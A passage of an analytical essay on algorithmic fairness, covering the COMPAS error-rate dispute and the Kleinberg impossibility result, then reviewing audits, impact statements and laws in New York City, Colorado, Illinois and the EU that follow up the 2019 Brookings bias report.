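Sweeney detected bias by comparing outcomes for two groups. Brookings recommends this as a first step, and also suggests simulating a model's predictions before using it. But unequal outcomes are not always unfair. Solon Barocas of Cornell University asked the roundtable to imagine a very accurate model that still produced different results for different groups: "This may be unfortunate, but is it fair?" Another test is whether the model is wrong more often about one group than the other, but the dispute over COMPAS showed that this does not settle whether a model is fair either.

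COMPAS is a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and judges have used it when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that it was biased because black defendants were more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated as high risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated as low risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that among defendants with the same high score, black and white people reoffended at almost the same rate. Both claims could be true at the same time.

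Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 defendants. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend if released. A tool flags some people in each group as high risk. In both groups, it catches 60% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
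| Everyone flagged | 375 | 150 |
| Flagged by mistake | 75 | 30 |
| Mistakes as a share of those who will not reoffend | 15% | 3.75% |

A person in group A who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. Northpointe's defense corresponds to the 80%, and ProPublica's complaint about false alarms to the last row. (ProPublica's other complaint, about people wrongly rated as low risk, does not arise here, because the tool misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups.)

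The gap follows from the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders that the tool catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then:

false alarm rate = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *c* at 0.6 and *v* at 0.8, the first two terms multiply to 0.15 for both groups. The last term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes some mistakes, the false alarm rates must differ.

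Someone could make the two groups' rates equal, but either way of doing so would have drawbacks. Raising group B's rate to 15% would mean flagging 120 harmless people instead of 30, and only half the flags in that group would then be correct. Lowering group A's rate to 3.75%, while keeping flags 80% accurate, would mean catching only 75 of its 500 reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general result of this kind for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. A score should mean the same thing in each group, so that about 70% of the people with a score of 70% reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not. All three can hold only if the tool predicts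 perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a human judge would not avoid the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up. Jon Kleinberg later took part in the Brookings roundtables.

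Courts do not observe every crime, so in practice "reoffending" means being arrested again. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behavior, part of the difference between 50% and 20% may result from those arrest practices. A tool could then satisfy Northpointe's test and still pass on the historical prejudice that the Brookings report describes as the first cause of bias.

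The authors conclude that fairness is "a human, not a mathematical, determination". They advise developers to look first for changes that reduce differences between groups without making the model worse overall. This is sometimes possible, as with facial analysis. When it is not, they want people to agree on principles for which error rates to equalize in which situations, and they want humans involved in any decision with serious consequences.

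This is sound but incomplete, because the report does not propose such principles for bail, lending or hiring, and it leaves open who should choose them. A legislature or a court could decide for a bail tool. A private company only following the report's advice would have to choose for itself, and its customers or job applicants might never learn which kind of mistake it accepts.

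## The report's remedies and what has become of them, 2019 to 2026

### The bias impact statement

The report's main proposal for companies is the bias impact statement, a list of questions for an operator (whoever uses an algorithm to make decisions) to answer while designing it. Brookings describes this as self-regulation. Operators first check that the planned use is legal, then answer the questions themselves. The report suggests starting with housing, employment, credit, criminal justice and health care, where the law already protects people.

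Suppose a company plans to rank job applicants with software that compares their résumés with those of past hires. The first questions are what the software will decide, whom it will affect most, and whether the training data are diverse and reliable. A careful team would notice that most past hires were men, and that the records show whom managers chose, not necessarily who would have done the job best. The team then has to say how it will test for bias and how large a gap between groups would call for a correction. Other questions are what the company stands to gain, what could go wrong and how it would respond. The rest cover outside groups, the diversity of the design team and the relevant laws.

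Answering the template's questions honestly might have alerted Amazon to problems with its recruiting tool before engineers built it. But a company can complete the statement with any answers. It could, for example, decide to act only if it selected women at less than half the rate of men. The questions about openness and feedback mention developers, internal partners, clients and customers, and a job applicant is usually none of these. Elsewhere the report suggests an advisory council of civil society groups, which could speak for applicants if the company chose to set one up.

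A year earlier, the AI Now Institute, then at New York University, had published a more demanding model for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). Before buying a system, an agency would disclose the system's purpose and reach, assess its likely effects on different communities, and plan how outside researchers could examine it. The public could then comment. The agency would have to renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. If it hid a system or assessed it badly, people could complain to an oversight body or go to court. Reisman and colleagues warned that without oversight, an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget".

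That warning is also the best objection to the Brookings statement, which no outsider has to read. AI Now wanted the public to get notice before an agency bought a system. The Brookings report described this model poorly, saying that it might lack forethought and oversight and that the public would get notice if bias appeared to have occurred.

A better defense of the lighter approach is that private companies differ from public agencies. A public agency owes citizens an explanation and can make disclosure a condition of its contracts. A private company has trade secrets to protect, and its staff may write more candidly about a system's faults if they do not expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read the answers. The authors also wanted continuing review and audits to supplement the statement for algorithms with more at stake.

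Governments have adopted parts of both ideas. By 2021 Canada required its agencies to complete a checklist-style assessment, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. A bill proposed in the US Congress in 2019 would have required companies with many users to complete assessments. New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, but City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on the agencies to declare what they use. These measures resemble the Brookings proposals, but legislators may not have drawn on them, because similar ideas, including AI Now's, were already circulating.

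### Audits in Allegheny County and New York City

The report also recommends that operators audit their algorithms regularly, and describes outside auditors as particularly valuable. Its main example is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the Department of Human Services introduced a tool in 2016 to help staff screen reports of suspected child abuse. The tool scored how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years or reported to the county again.

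The county commissioned an independent evaluation and asked other researchers to look for discrimination. In 2017 they found differences in error rates between racial groups. White children with the highest risk scores were less likely to be removed from home than black children with similar scores. The county responded to the findings when it rebuilt the tool, and introduced the new version in November 2018.

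The gap has at least two possible explanations. The tool may have overstated the risk to white children, or officials may have removed black children more readily when the risk was the same. Removal rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, because removal is an official decision. If officials were the cause, changing the software would not have fixed the problem. The Brookings report does not say whether the new version narrowed the gap.

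Allegheny County had volunteered for scrutiny, but New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires audits. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the 80% rule of thumb that Sweeney had applied to advertisements. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool unless another law prohibited it.

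If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss differences among the top scorers. An employer that interviews only the top few applicants could report equal shares for men and women even if all of those few were men.

Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers their tools. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two companies can use identical software and have different duties.

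Employers also have a financial reason not to publish poor results. The highest fine, $1,500 a day, is $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Nearly all of the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have declined to publish them.

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a failing ratio. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women, and 10 of 50 people whose sex is unknown. Leaving out the unknown group, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. If those 50 people were all women, the women's rate would be 55 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.73.

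The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17. They also found that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the right department. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, had already concluded that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

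The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more staff and money. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools now.

Local Law 144's main faults were in its scope, measurements and enforcement, so it does not show that audits are useless. But few employers published audits even under a legal duty, so a voluntary recommendation would probably not persuade many more. Voluntary audits might still help companies that want to find their own mistakes in private, though the public would have to trust the companies' own account of the results.

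### Civil rights law

The report recommended that Congress clarify how laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 apply online, since most of these laws predate the internet. It did not include draft changes, and it left open, for example, whether the maker of a hiring tool should share liability with the employer that uses it.

Since 2025 the federal government has moved in the opposite direction. Executive Order 14281 rejected much of the use of disparate impact, the theory that unequal results can be a basis for liability. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, to drop the theory. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion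 that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Its lawyers argue that the threat of liability pushed employers to discriminate by race to even out results.

This is a serious objection, because an employer could avoid trouble by hiring to a quota. But employers can often correct an unjustified gap without treating any applicant differently because of race. In the *Griggs* case, the company could have dropped its diploma requirement for everyone. The department's lawyers also object that disparate impact overemphasizes race at the start of employment decisions. That reasoning is a problem for the 2019 report, because an employer cannot compare outcomes by race without looking at race. As Bloomberg Government notes, the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

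An employer that stops testing still runs a legal risk. The opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end private lawsuits and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Some states have gone further than federal law. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice (National Law Review, 2026). The Illinois law is close to what the Brookings report had sought from Congress.

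Colorado went further still, but replaced its law before it took effect. The 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their high-risk systems every year. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops both duties. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the new law covers transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

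Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the replacement law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May 2026, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. People in Colorado will learn more about automated decisions, but companies will not have the specific duty to prevent discrimination that the 2024 act would have imposed.

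### Sandboxes and safe harbors

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out new products under lighter rules for a limited time while a regulator watches. The Brookings report took the idea from finance, where Britain and Arizona had tried it, and suggested extending it to algorithms. Someone can still lose a loan because of a biased model tested in a sandbox, even if the regulator learns from the mistake. The report accepted that sandboxes need active oversight, but did not say who would compensate people harmed in one. The EU has since decided to use sandboxes more widely for AI and plans one at EU level from 2028.

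Under the proposed safe harbors, a regulator would specify conduct that will not break the law. The safe harbors would protect companies that collect sensitive data, such as people's race, specifically to detect and reduce bias.

The report cited Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a precedent, but it is a poor match. Section 230 shields websites from liability for what their users do, while an employer or lender would be asking for protection from liability for its own conduct.

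A company that collects data on race to look for discrimination could then use it to discriminate, or lose it in a breach. The EU has tried to address these risks by setting detailed conditions on the use of such data. Article 10(5) of its 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a.

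According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. It must also limit reuse of the data, keep them secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The new article extends the permission to companies that only use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The EU's data protection authorities had accepted the principle in January 2026 but urged legislators to keep the use strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review.

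Article 4a is narrower than a full safe harbor. It lets a company use the data, but gives it no immunity if the test reveals discrimination. In the United States, the risk of liability for discrimination helps discourage employers from publishing audits. Wright and colleagues noted in 2024 that no federal body had issued guidance on a safe harbor for audits done under a state or local law.

The same amending law postponed the duties that would give many companies a reason to run these tests. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules for a large class of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Until then, the AI Act allows these companies to use sensitive data to check for bias but does not require them to do so.

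### Teams, human judgment and public literacy

In their remaining proposals, the authors recommended diverse design teams and, for risky decisions, wanted engineers to work with lawyers, marketers and outside experts. Such a team is more likely to notice a problem, but it may not have the authority to delay a profitable product, and the authors did not propose giving it that authority.

The Brookings report also calls for people to monitor an algorithm after its launch and to make the final judgment in serious cases. Colorado's new law includes human review. But reviewers may also have prejudices, and Allegheny County's figures could reflect officials' decisions as well as errors in the tool. Human review is most useful when someone also checks the reviewers' decisions.

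Finally, Barton and her coauthors hope that the public will learn how algorithms work and report bias. This knowledge is of limited use to job applicants who do not know that software rejected them or cannot see how it treated other applicants. New York's law requires notice, but an applicant who asks for a human decision may not get one, because employers generally do not have to offer an alternative. DLA Piper describes the AI literacy rules in the EU's AI Act as concerning organizations and the systems they use, so the rules help recruiters more than applicants.

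### Compared with the Accountability Program

Barton does not appear to have compared the 2019 proposals with the Accountability Program, which she used to run. Both rely on companies to cooperate, but the program also had written rules, monitored companies itself, published its decisions and could refer companies to the government.

The 2019 report gives companies questions to answer rather than rules. It recommends outside audits but leaves companies to arrange them. It also suggests public recognition for companies with good practices but names no one to award or withdraw it. No standing body would question a company that ignored all of these recommendations.

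Barton's program would be hard to copy directly. Her staff could check an opt-out cookie from outside the company, against a standard the industry had agreed on. An investigator looking for bias in a hiring tool usually needs the employer's records of who applied and who advanced. Even a monitor with full access would still need someone to set the standard, because there is no comparable agreement on which error rates should be equal.

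Parts of the model could still carry over. Sweeney found a racial pattern in advertisements without help from Google, and Buolamwini tested commercial facial-analysis products. An independent monitor could run similar tests and publish the results. It could also ask companies to state publicly that they complete bias impact statements and commission yearly audits. A company that broke this promise would risk an FTC deception case, as it would under the advertising rules.

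BBB National Programs, which took over the national programs of Barton's former employer, would be a natural candidate to do for biased algorithms what Barton's staff did for online advertising. In *In the Networked Economy, Every Company is in the Trust Business*, an article first published in *Forbes*, the organization says its work extends into "AI transparency", particularly for AI agents that make decisions. It argues, much as Barton did, that regulation alone cannot keep up with technology and that companies should help to set standards. The article gives examples of casework on advertising claims and privacy, but none on algorithmic bias, and it describes no rules or monitoring for AI like those of the Accountability Program. The organization may have other AI projects, but the article does not show that it has taken on this role.
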